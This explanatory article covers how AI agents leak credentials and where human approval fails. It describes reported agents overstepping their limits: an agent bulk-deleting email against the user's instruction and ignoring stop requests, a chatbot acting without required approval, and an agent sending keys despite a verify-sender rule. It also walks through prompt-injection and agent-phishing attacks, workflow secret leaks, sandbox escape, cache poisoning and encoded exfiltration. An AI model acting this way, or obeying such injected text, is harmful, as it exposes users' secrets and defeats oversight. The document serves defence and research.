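# Credential Leaks by AI Agents and the Limits of Human Approval

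## How agents reach credentials and when they ask permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a command line or a web client. Programmers use agents to write and test code, companies run them in the automated pipelines that build and release software, and some people let them sort email or book travel. The access agents need for this work often includes credentials (or secrets), which are passwords, access keys and tokens that let whoever holds them act on an account or system. An agent leaks a credential when it sends it somewhere the owner did not authorise, which security engineers call exfiltration. The agent may do this by mistake or because an attacker induced it to.

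The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, in which the software asks a person to approve or deny a single action before the agent takes it. The protection this gives depends on which actions trigger a prompt and whether the person can tell a dangerous request from a routine one.

### The working loop

On its own, a language model can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, says the harness's jobs include accessing files, running commands, checking permissions and running the loop that chains actions together.

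In that loop, the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools it may call. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context, the accumulated text it works from. The model then chooses its next step based on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has the same design, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

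Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. In the first turn, the model issues a call to run the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The last turn has no tool call, only a sentence telling the user that the bug is fixed. The model chose the commands and their order, since the user had given it only a file and a goal. A bigger job can take dozens of calls. If a person or a rule refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the result and typically tries another way or reports that it could not continue.

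The model picks each step based on what it has just read, so a stray sentence in a file or on a web page can change what it does next. But the model acts on the machine only through the harness, which can hold back a call before it runs.

### Where credentials sit

The agent didn't need any secrets to fix the tests, but it could probably have read some. A program generally runs with the rights of the user who starts it, whether a person or a model chose the command. Claude Code can run any command its user could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

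Many tools on a developer's machine keep their keys in configuration files. The command-line client for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reads its settings and keys from files that AWS describes as plaintext, so any program that can open them can read the keys. AWS documents that the client also accepts keys from environment variables, which are named values that a command-line session passes to the programs it starts, including those an agent runs. A keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords, is a better place for keys because a program has to request the secret instead of just opening a file. It helps less once a tool has fetched the secret and put it in a variable for its own use.

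A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test, package and publish code, usually with nobody watching. The jobs need credentials to download private code or publish the result, and pipelines commonly supply them as environment variables. Amazon's cloud machines can also provide temporary credentials to any code running on them, according to AWS. An agent that runs as a step in a job on one of these machines can therefore get those credentials too.

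Agents have few limits on what they can reach unless someone sets them. The University of Vermont warns users in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the agent comes with no file restrictions configured and can reach authentication keys once it runs a shell command. According to Anthropic, even commands run inside Claude Code's sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, can by default read the whole computer except certain directories. The agent therefore gets its user's access without any information about what the user intended that access for. OpenAI tells companies in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may give access to a system but does not establish which actions its holder has authority to take.

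### Three conditions for an induced leak

An attacker can make an agent leak a secret only if three conditions hold: the agent can reach the secret, the attacker's instructions can reach the agent, and the agent can send data out. The best-known name for this combination comes from the software developer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which lists private data, untrusted content and external communication.

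An agent can send data out through any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, as a single tool that met all three conditions. It could read public issues, which an attacker might have filed, and it could also open private code and publish changes.

Under Meta's design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no real mail to forward, can write only to trusted recipients,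 or must show each draft to a person before sending it.

Meta credits Willison, but its rule is broader because "change state" also covers actions that send no data anywhere, such as deleting files or altering a live database. Meta and Willison also differ on tasks that need all three properties. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, and he considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards. Meta allows the agent to proceed under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

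That exception matters for a coding agent on a laptop, which reads other people's code, runs on the same machine as its user's keys and has a network connection. Under Meta's rule, its safety often depends on the person who approves its actions. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, either of which can expose a secret without an attacker.

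### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when it comes through the user, who might paste in steps that a stranger sent, and indirect when it is in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a code file.

Willison reports an indirect attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The agent read an online integration guide containing instructions in one-pixel type, too small for a person to notice. It then collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by visiting a malicious site in a browser it could operate.

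Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website treats a visitor's input as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the input to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. The harness can label one passage as the user's and another as a web page, but the model still receives everything as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes). It is trained to follow the labels, and can fail to do so. A model also can't simply ignore every instruction outside the user's message, because users want it to follow some of them. For example, a project's notes may tell contributors to run the tests before each change, and most users would want the agent to comply.

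Training makes attacks harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. Those rates are low for most purposes, but they are less reassuring when one successful attack is enough to obtain an access key.

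### What a permission prompt asks

Because the model may fail to refuse, the harness can ask a person to approve the action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks to run tests by showing a short description, the exact command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes once, say yes and ask not to see that kind of command again, or say no. The second option creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a type of action run without a prompt. For a shell command, the rule also applies in later sessions on the same project, whereas a standing approval of file edits ends with the session. Users can also write their own rules, including rules that always ask or always deny, and a matching deny rule overrides any permission.

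When Claude Code launched, Anthropic recounts, it could read without asking but needed approval for writes, shell commands and network access. The company reasoned that its users were developers who could read a command and judge the risk, but its telemetry later showed that they approved roughly 93% of prompts. Recent versions normally start in a mode where a second model, called a permission classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. The original arrangement remains available as Manual mode, in which only reads run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

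The reads that an agent can make without permission matter most for credentials. Claude Code runs shell commands it treats as read-only without a prompt unless the user has restricted them, and these include commands that print a file or search its text. A secret can therefore pass from a file into the model's context without the user knowing, and the user is asked only when the agent tries to send something out. Catching a leak can then depend on one request near the end, which the user has to judge from a line of command text. A user who approves a test run also approves whatever the code in the tests will do, but the prompt does not display that code.

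Practitioners seem aware of the gap. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Participants based their understanding on what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were less clear about how the agent uses data behind the scenes.

### How products differ

Claude Code is one of several designs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts current systems by who decides and when: people approve each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions automatically, or people write reusable rules in advance. Many products combine these approaches.

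*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, covering 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents tried out in late May and early June 2026. The proposals variously aim to spare the user work, define rules formally, and enforce them deterministically, so that the outcome does not depend on a model's judgement. Every proposal pursues at least one of these aims, but none achieves all three. The commercial agents mostly neglected these aims and asked the user instead.

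| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | A choice of "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Stop a model from approving some actions under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Asked for access, for example to delete files in a folder | Take back a permission from a session that had received it |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Asked about every action that a permission setting covered | Approve actions in advance |
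| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | No permission settings | Approve or deny the agent's actions |
| Codex (desktop) | Asked by default, with optional review by a model | Turn on the model's review for some tools only |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The harm was small because no message was sent, but the setting appeared to put the user in control when it depended on the model whether the user was asked at all.

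Commercial products did better than the proposals at letting users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow this, and some apply a single decision to all similar future cases.

### Telling an agent to ask first

Many people also rely on a simpler safeguard, telling the agent in ordinary words to check before acting. In February 2026, this failed publicly for Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk. In the exchange that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote to the agent four times between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last three times trying to stop it, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had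 to run to the computer. There she killed all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Yue traced the failure to compaction, in which a harness summarises a long conversation to make room for more. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may also lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation when the harness summarises it.

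No attacker took part. The deletion was overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, and Yan takes it as evidence that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's instruction was one passage in the model's context, and OpenClaw stopped following it when that passage was lost. An enforced permission rule is part of the harness instead. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. A permission prompt enforced by the harness would have stopped OpenClaw before it deleted the first message and let Yue refuse, unless she had already saved a rule allowing it to delete mail.

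## The pasted prompt that sent out AWS keys

In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email after it lost her instruction. That same month, in an exercise at Anthropic, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials because it followed instructions that its user had given it but an attacker had written.

In a red-team exercise, where a company's own staff play the attacker to look for weaknesses, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to paste it into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt read like a routine task with some setup steps. One step told Claude to read the file where the AWS command-line client keeps its keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the keys out 24 times.

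All three conditions for an induced leak were present. Claude Code ran with the employee's permissions, so it could open the key file. It could also reach the outside address over the network, and the employee had pasted the attacker's instructions into it.

### What 24 runs out of 25 can show

The prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 repeat runs (96%), with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99.9%. Even at the lower end, it would succeed in four runs out of five, so the leak was not a fluke.

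The interval covers only the chance variation between runs of the same prompt in the same setting. The researcher had written that prompt to succeed, so the 96% rate does not estimate how often malicious prompts work in general. The exercise also does not show how often employees would agree to run one, since Anthropic describes only one employee who did.

Anthropic does not name the model, explain the one run that failed, or say whether Claude Code showed a permission prompt before the data left. The last omission limits what the exercise can show about human approval. Claude Code originally required approval before using the network. If it showed a prompt here, the employee approved the transfer, but if a saved allow rule or a looser setting had removed the prompt, nobody reviewed the transfer.

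### Why the user's intent could not serve as the check

Anthropic says the defences it builds into and around the model "anchor on user intent", meaning they compare what the agent is about to do with what the user wants. This works well against many indirect injections. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the agent reads the page and then prepares to upload a key file. The user's request doesn't call for an upload, which suggests that the instruction came from somewhere else.

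In the February exercise there was no mismatch, because the user's own message included the upload as one of its steps. The employee presumably wanted to help a colleague and did not mean to give away any keys. But a software check can infer the employee's wishes only from the words the employee enters, and the researcher had supplied those words. A more careful reading of the message would only have strengthened the evidence that the user had asked for the upload.

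Asking the employee to confirm would have been a weak remedy for the same reason. A permission prompt might have drawn attention to the file name or the address, but the researcher had already persuaded the employee who would have answered it.

Anthropic concludes that there was nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch. That is true of a classifier that looks for departures from the user's request, but a classifier could also judge the action on its own. Sending an encoded key file to an unfamiliar address is suspicious whoever asks for it. But some legitimate work looks similar. A developer setting up a build pipeline may well want an agent to upload a key to the service that will run it. To tell the two apart, the classifier would need a list of the addresses the company trusts, and a company that has such a list can enforce it on the network without a model.

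Developers can also tell the model which parts of a message the user pasted. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the model following instructions inside pasted text as a problem developers may see, and refers them to a section on marking such text. Marking should help when a user pastes a report to summarise or an error log to diagnose, because the model can then treat the text as material to work on. It should help much less when the user pastes a prompt for the model to carry out, as the employee did.

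### The comparison with a contractor

Anthropic believes a human contractor who received the same script would have done the same thing. The company reports no test of this on people, but there is some indirect evidence. In *PromptFix*, a post for the security company Evoke, Rebholz likens the exercise to ClickFix, a common trick in which an attacker gets people to paste a malicious command into their own computers. Most often the command downloads a program that steals their credentials.

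ClickFix shows that people will run commands a stranger gives them, but its victims are more like the employee than the contractor. Many of them cannot interpret the command they run, whereas the contractor would have to understand an instruction to copy out someone's keys and then carry it out. Some contractors would do so, particularly new ones who assumed the client had a reason. Others would call the client to ask, and the question alone might make the client look at the script properly for the first time. Claude could also have stopped to ask, but it completed the transfer in 24 of the 25 runs.

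The comparison to a contractor is more convincing as an argument about access. A careful company protects its keys by giving a contractor a separate account that can open only what the job requires, rather than relying on the contractor to be suspicious. But Claude Code was working with the employee's own access.

### Resistance to indirect injection

Claude resists malicious instructions much better when they arrive in web pages, files or tool output. The low success rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark of such attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 did far worse. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

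TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic has since moved to a newer benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated the old one. Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in which agents write code, call tools or operate graphical interfaces.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
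|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark reported by The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Because the benchmark changed, we cannot tell from these figures whether Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.7. The figures on the newer benchmark trend downwards. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on that test. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described Opus 5.5 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

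Comparable figures for other companies' models are scarce. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection results. A public competition run by Gray Swan compared models across companies, with 464 people making more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rates leave out any leak that a user could have noticed.

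The route the instructions took may not explain the whole difference between 24 out of 25 in the exercise and 0.1% for Opus 4.7 on the benchmark. The benchmark figure is an average over many attacks, most of which fail, while the exercise repeated a single prompt. A fairer comparison would deliver the same attacks by both routes.

The results for Opus 5.5 are better evidence that the route matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on all its prompt injection evaluations, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the weak point is text that staff paste in themselves. The model thus became easier to attack through its own user, even as it became harder to attack through web pages and tools. In tests without the released product's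 extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

After the February exercise, the team shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so an agent could now come across the prompt without any employee pasting it. The team added a canary string, a distinctive marker that would alert them if anything picked up the text. Rebholz applies the 96% success rate to this danger as well, which probably overstates it. Those agents would have read the prompt in a Slack message rather than received it from a user, and Claude is much better at resisting instructions it encounters that way.

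### A request from "Dan"

An attacker can also skip the user and write to the agent directly. *Phishing for Lobsters* (June 2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes tests of an OpenClaw agent that managed a Gmail inbox. Varonis filled the inbox with made-up business material, including mock AWS keys, and ran each test with two sets of instructions. One set dealt only with productivity. The other also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify a sender's identity before acting on a request. The underlying models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

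In the first test, an email from an outside Gmail account, signed as the team lead, "Dan", asked for access to the staging environment, a copy of a live system that programmers use for testing. Dan supposedly needed it to deal with an urgent fault. Under both sets of instructions, the agent searched the mailbox, found the AWS keys along with database and server logins, and sent them all to the attacker in plain text. In its reasoning afterwards, it acknowledged that it had broken the rule about verifying senders. When a second email casually asked for a customer list to finish a presentation, the agent sent the details of 247 fictional companies, again under both sets of instructions.

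The agent was much warier of suspicious websites. It stopped before giving a malicious app access to a Google account. It also withheld its real credentials from a fake gift-card page, although under the basic instructions it opened the page and entered made-up ones. Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at recognising technical tricks and worse at sensing that a colleague's request is odd. The claim about colleagues' requests is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark about the contractor, and neither company reports a test on people. Varonis also does not give the number of runs, so its results show that such a leak can happen, but not how often.

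Dan's email was an indirect injection in the broad sense, since the agent received the request through content it read. Varonis prefers the term "agent phishing" because the email contained no hidden instructions, only a believable request, and the agent's mistake was to act before checking who had made it. A check could have shown that the sender was not the agent's user and that the address did not belong to the company. In the February exercise, by contrast, the instructions came from an employee who was authorized to instruct Claude Code, so verifying the employee's identity would have revealed nothing wrong.

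Human approval is also more promising against an email like Dan's. Varonis recommends requiring it before an agent forwards credentials or writes to anyone for the first time. The employee at Anthropic had already accepted the attacker's story, but the mailbox's owner would not have seen the request before and might know that Dan never writes from Gmail.

Stricter instructions may help too, though the evidence is mixed. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. Its instructions prohibited it from revealing any credentials in response to an email, while Varonis had told its agent to verify the sender. A flat prohibition is less prone to error because the agent does not have to decide whether the sender is really Dan. But the two tests also used different models, so the wording may not explain the difference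 in results. Willison thinks training has made these attacks much harder, yet he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because thousands of failed attempts do not guarantee that the next one will fail.

Varonis describes the fixes that worked in its tests as "architectural rather than prompt-based", but the first on its list is a better instruction file, which had stopped neither the credential leak nor the customer leak. Other proposals put the limit outside the model. One would narrow the data an agent can search when an outsider's email triggers the task. Another would stop the agent from starting correspondence with unfamiliar addresses, but that rule would also have to cover replies, since Dan wrote first.

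### The controls that would have held

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the leak in the February exercise. It names two, and either could have been enough. File restrictions would have kept Claude out of the folder with the AWS keys, leaving it no keys to send. Egress controls would have blocked the upload whatever the user intended, even after Claude had read and encoded the keys. Neither limit depends on recognising the prompt as malicious. The employee failed to recognise it, and Claude failed to treat it as malicious in 24 of 25 runs.

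## Secrets leaked from GitHub workflows with no one asked

In Anthropic's February exercise, an employee was at the keyboard, so a permission prompt could have reached someone. Many software projects also run agents on GitHub, where they start automatically and work without a user. During 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that a stranger could make such agents reveal credentials by submitting text to a public project. In one case, an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish a tampered package, probably after attacking such an agent.

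### How a stranger's text reaches a workflow agent

GitHub stores each software project in a repository, which holds the code and its history. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, usually to report a bug or ask for a feature. An outsider who wants to change the code copies the repository, edits the copy, called a fork, and submits the changes as a pull request. The maintainers then decide whether to merge them into the project's code.

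Projects automate much of this work with workflows, which are files listing the jobs GitHub should run when something happens, such as someone opening an issue. The jobs run on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. Depending on the configuration, a runner may receive a GitHub token for the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to outside services (Microsoft, 2026).

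A conventional workflow runs the same tests regardless of an issue's wording, but an agent's actions can depend on it. Maintainers use such agents to label issues, reply to bug reports and review proposed code. Even an agent that only adds labels normally holds one secret, the API key for its model. It also reads text from strangers and can usually write on the project's public pages, so it meets all three conditions for an induced leak.

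A permission prompt would be useless here because a stranger's post can start the job at any hour, when there may be no one to answer it. Instead, the maintainer lists the agent's permitted tools in the workflow file. This list works like a set of allow rules, and the maintainer writes it before seeing any of the text the agent will act on.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan confirmed that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

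Anthropic's agent checks pull requests for security flaws. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request and the agent posted its own API key as a comment. Google's agent received the title and text of an issue as part of its prompt. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Google's agent published its full Gemini key on GitHub, where anyone could read it.

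GitHub's agent takes an issue that someone has assigned to it and writes a pull request by itself. Like the other two, it relied on the model's training and instructions to resist attacks, but GitHub had added three controls in the surrounding software: a filter on the environment variables the agent could see, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. Guan reports getting past all three controls.

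The attacker needed no server because the instructions and the leaked secrets both passed through GitHub. Egress control is therefore less useful here than it would have been in the February exercise, because a workflow agent has to contact GitHub to do its job, and a single public comment there is enough to expose a key.

The attack works only if the workflow's settings let the agent run on an outsider's text while it holds secrets, and give it some way to publish. By default, GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger withholds the repository's secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, so a stranger's pull request can expose much less. But without those secrets the agent has no key to reach its model, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions have a reason to use the `pull_request_target` trigger instead, which does supply them.

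The default doesn't protect against attacks through issues, because opening an issue doesn't involve a fork. A workflow that starts when someone opens an issue can use the repository's secrets, whoever that person is. The only remaining barrier is the agent's own check on who may start it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both require that person to have write permission by default, but a maintainer can switch the check off. CyberScoop quotes the security company Aikido as warning that a Claude workflow without the check would "almost always" allow an attacker to leak a privileged GitHub token.

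Google paid a bounty of $1,337 for the Gemini report. Guan's results are research demonstrations, but attackers were trying similar things. Microsoft observed prompt injection attempts against several vendors' agents in public repositories, some of them in comments that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to the model. In a copy of a large documentation project, someone got an agent to prepare a change that would have stolen login tokens from the site's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy for practice.

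That change could have caused damage only after a maintainer or an automated rule merged it, so a human reviewer still had a chance to catch it. Reviewing at that stage can't help with a leaked key, because the agent has already published it.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have reported 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to sort and answer new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reported that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and that it copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt and let Claude run any shell command.

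The workflow's GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the only secret directly exposed was an Anthropic API key. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to other workflows, which ran every night. But all these workflows shared a cache, where GitHub stores downloaded files so that jobs don't have to fetch them each time. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could replace cached files with malicious ones, which the nightly job would then load while it had access to the publishing tokens.

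Cline also had a human check, since maintainers had to approve production releases. It didn't help, because the sites that distribute Cline tie a token to a publisher or a package, not to a type of release. A token stolen from the nightly job could therefore publish a production version without a maintainer's approval.

Khan reports reproducing only the first step, using a separate copy of the repository and a personal API key. Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the workflow the same day.

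By then someone else had probably attacked Cline. Its nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate attacks on caches. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all of the credentials.

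In fact, Cline had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, with an added step that installed OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's email. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the version was available for about eight hours. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline's own program was unchanged, and the company described OpenClaw as non-malicious. Still, developers who updated Cline got a second agent they had not chosen, and someone with worse intentions could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole their credentials.

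Cline confirmed that the exposed token was used to publish the package, but no one has publicly confirmed how the attacker got it. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious route. The case is therefore firm evidence that a stolen token can get around a company's release approval, but weaker evidence that the attacker got the token by attacking an agent.

Researchers later used a similar route against OpenAI, a much larger company. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how an issue gave them control of the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. An agent that suggested labels for new issues followed their instructions and ran their code. They then escaped from the agent's sandbox, read secrets from the memory of another process and poisoned a cache.

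Worty and Madder report no malicious release, and OpenAI allowed them to publish their account, which appeared in November 2026. They had started working together about six months earlier, so they must have found the path at OpenAI after Khan described the one at Cline. The path at OpenAI was still open then, even though the company builds agents itself.

### The vendors' own configurations

Cline's maintainers had switched off the check on who could start their agent, and Anthropic had done the same in an example workflow for sorting issues that it offered to other projects. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) says that many repositories inherited the weakness from this example, but gives no count. In its documentation, Anthropic called the setting "a significant security risk" and advised using it only where the workflow had very limited permissions, such as the right to edit issues.

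RyotaK argues that even those permissions are too broad. The workflow still holds an API key, and Claude posted a summary of its work on a public page. An attacker could get the workflow's GitHub token through that summary, then use the token to edit an issue after a trusted person opened it but before Claude read it. A second workflow with wider permissions would treat the attacker's text as the trusted person's, and the attacker could go on to take over the repository.

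The default check was itself flawed because it accepted any request from a GitHub App, a type of automated account, even if the project had never installed that app. Anthropic ran a workflow with this flaw in the repository for its GitHub action, the package that other projects use to run Claude Code in their workflows. An attacker could have changed the action's code and reached every project that depended on it.

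Anthropic fixed the flaw in the check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it. It fixed the problems with the example in several rounds between February and April. Anthropic turned the public summary off by default, made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow started, and removed secrets from the environment variables of commands that Claude runs. It paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

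Microsoft then found a leak that the last of these fixes did not prevent. Claude's file-reading tool ran inside the main program, which still held the secrets, and not as a separate command. In a lab test, Claude used the tool to open a system file that lists the program's environment variables, and found the Anthropic API key. GitHub's scanner normally removes text that looks like a known type of key, but it missed this one because Claude had printed it in an altered form. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May.

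At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on three vendors' agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged attacked each agent in its vendor's own repository with its default configuration, so no vendor could blame a customer's mistake. In each case, the software marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that mark to take a more powerful action than the original decision had allowed for.

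| Agent | What failed | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A safety check treated part of a command as harmless text, but it could start a program. After a repair, secrets left through reads that needed no approval, and later through a pre-approved website. | Anthropic issued a series of patches |
| Gemini CLI | Google removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, but the commands could still read them from the process that had started them. | Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed how the agent decides what to trust when no user is present |
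| Codex | One stage of a workflow could write to an instruction file that a later stage, with more privileges, treated as trusted. | OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs |

Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be exposed. Meged's advice to them was "Read the defaults, not the documentation". This also fits Anthropic's example workflow, which used an option that the company's documentation described as risky.

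The pre-approved website was Hugging Face, where people share AI models. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could visit any address on the site without a permission prompt, including pages that an attacker had created. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record of the flaw (CVE-2026-54316), explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker who had already injected instructions could therefore make the agent request files in a pattern that encoded a secret, then read the secret from the download counts.

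The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. The record gives it a medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. The flaw affected developers at the keyboard, not only unattended workflows. A developer who had chosen to approve every web request would have seen no prompt for this one, because Anthropic had already approved the whole site. A list of allowed tools in the workflow file didn't restrict these requests either.

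### Project settings that ran before the trust question

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code first asks whether they trust it. Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received reports of three other flaws that let code run before the developer had answered.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a pull request. The repository contains a Claude Code settings file that defines a hook, a command the harness runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before it displayed the trust question, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could answer no.

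The command could have read the developer's stored keys. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because the harness ran the hook without calling the model. Anthropic learned of all three flaws through its disclosure programme and does not report that any attacker used them.

Each fix made Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine like requests from the internet. The trust question can now prevent the attack, but it covers the whole folder, so a developer who says yes without checking the settings also accepts the hook.

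Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* summarises GitSpawn, an attack that the company Manifold Security described in September 2026. Most of the agents that Manifold examined run commands from git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, as soon as they launch, to learn about the project. An attacker could use this easily overlooked step to run code with all the user's privileges.

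### Limiting triggers, tokens and contact with outside text

Approval failed in these cases because no one had a chance to refuse the action before it happened. On a developer's computer, vendors can often fix this by having the tool ask first, as Anthropic did with project settings. A workflow runs with no one there to ask, so its maintainers have to limit who can start the agent and what it can access.

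The simplest limit is to let only people with write access start the agent. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, advises keeping this restriction even when a workflow seems to have no way to send data out. A maintainer must then start the agent for each outside issue, which is work that automatic sorting was meant to save. This brings a person back into the process, but that person may not see instructions hidden in a comment. The restriction itself can also fail, as Anthropic's flawed check shows.

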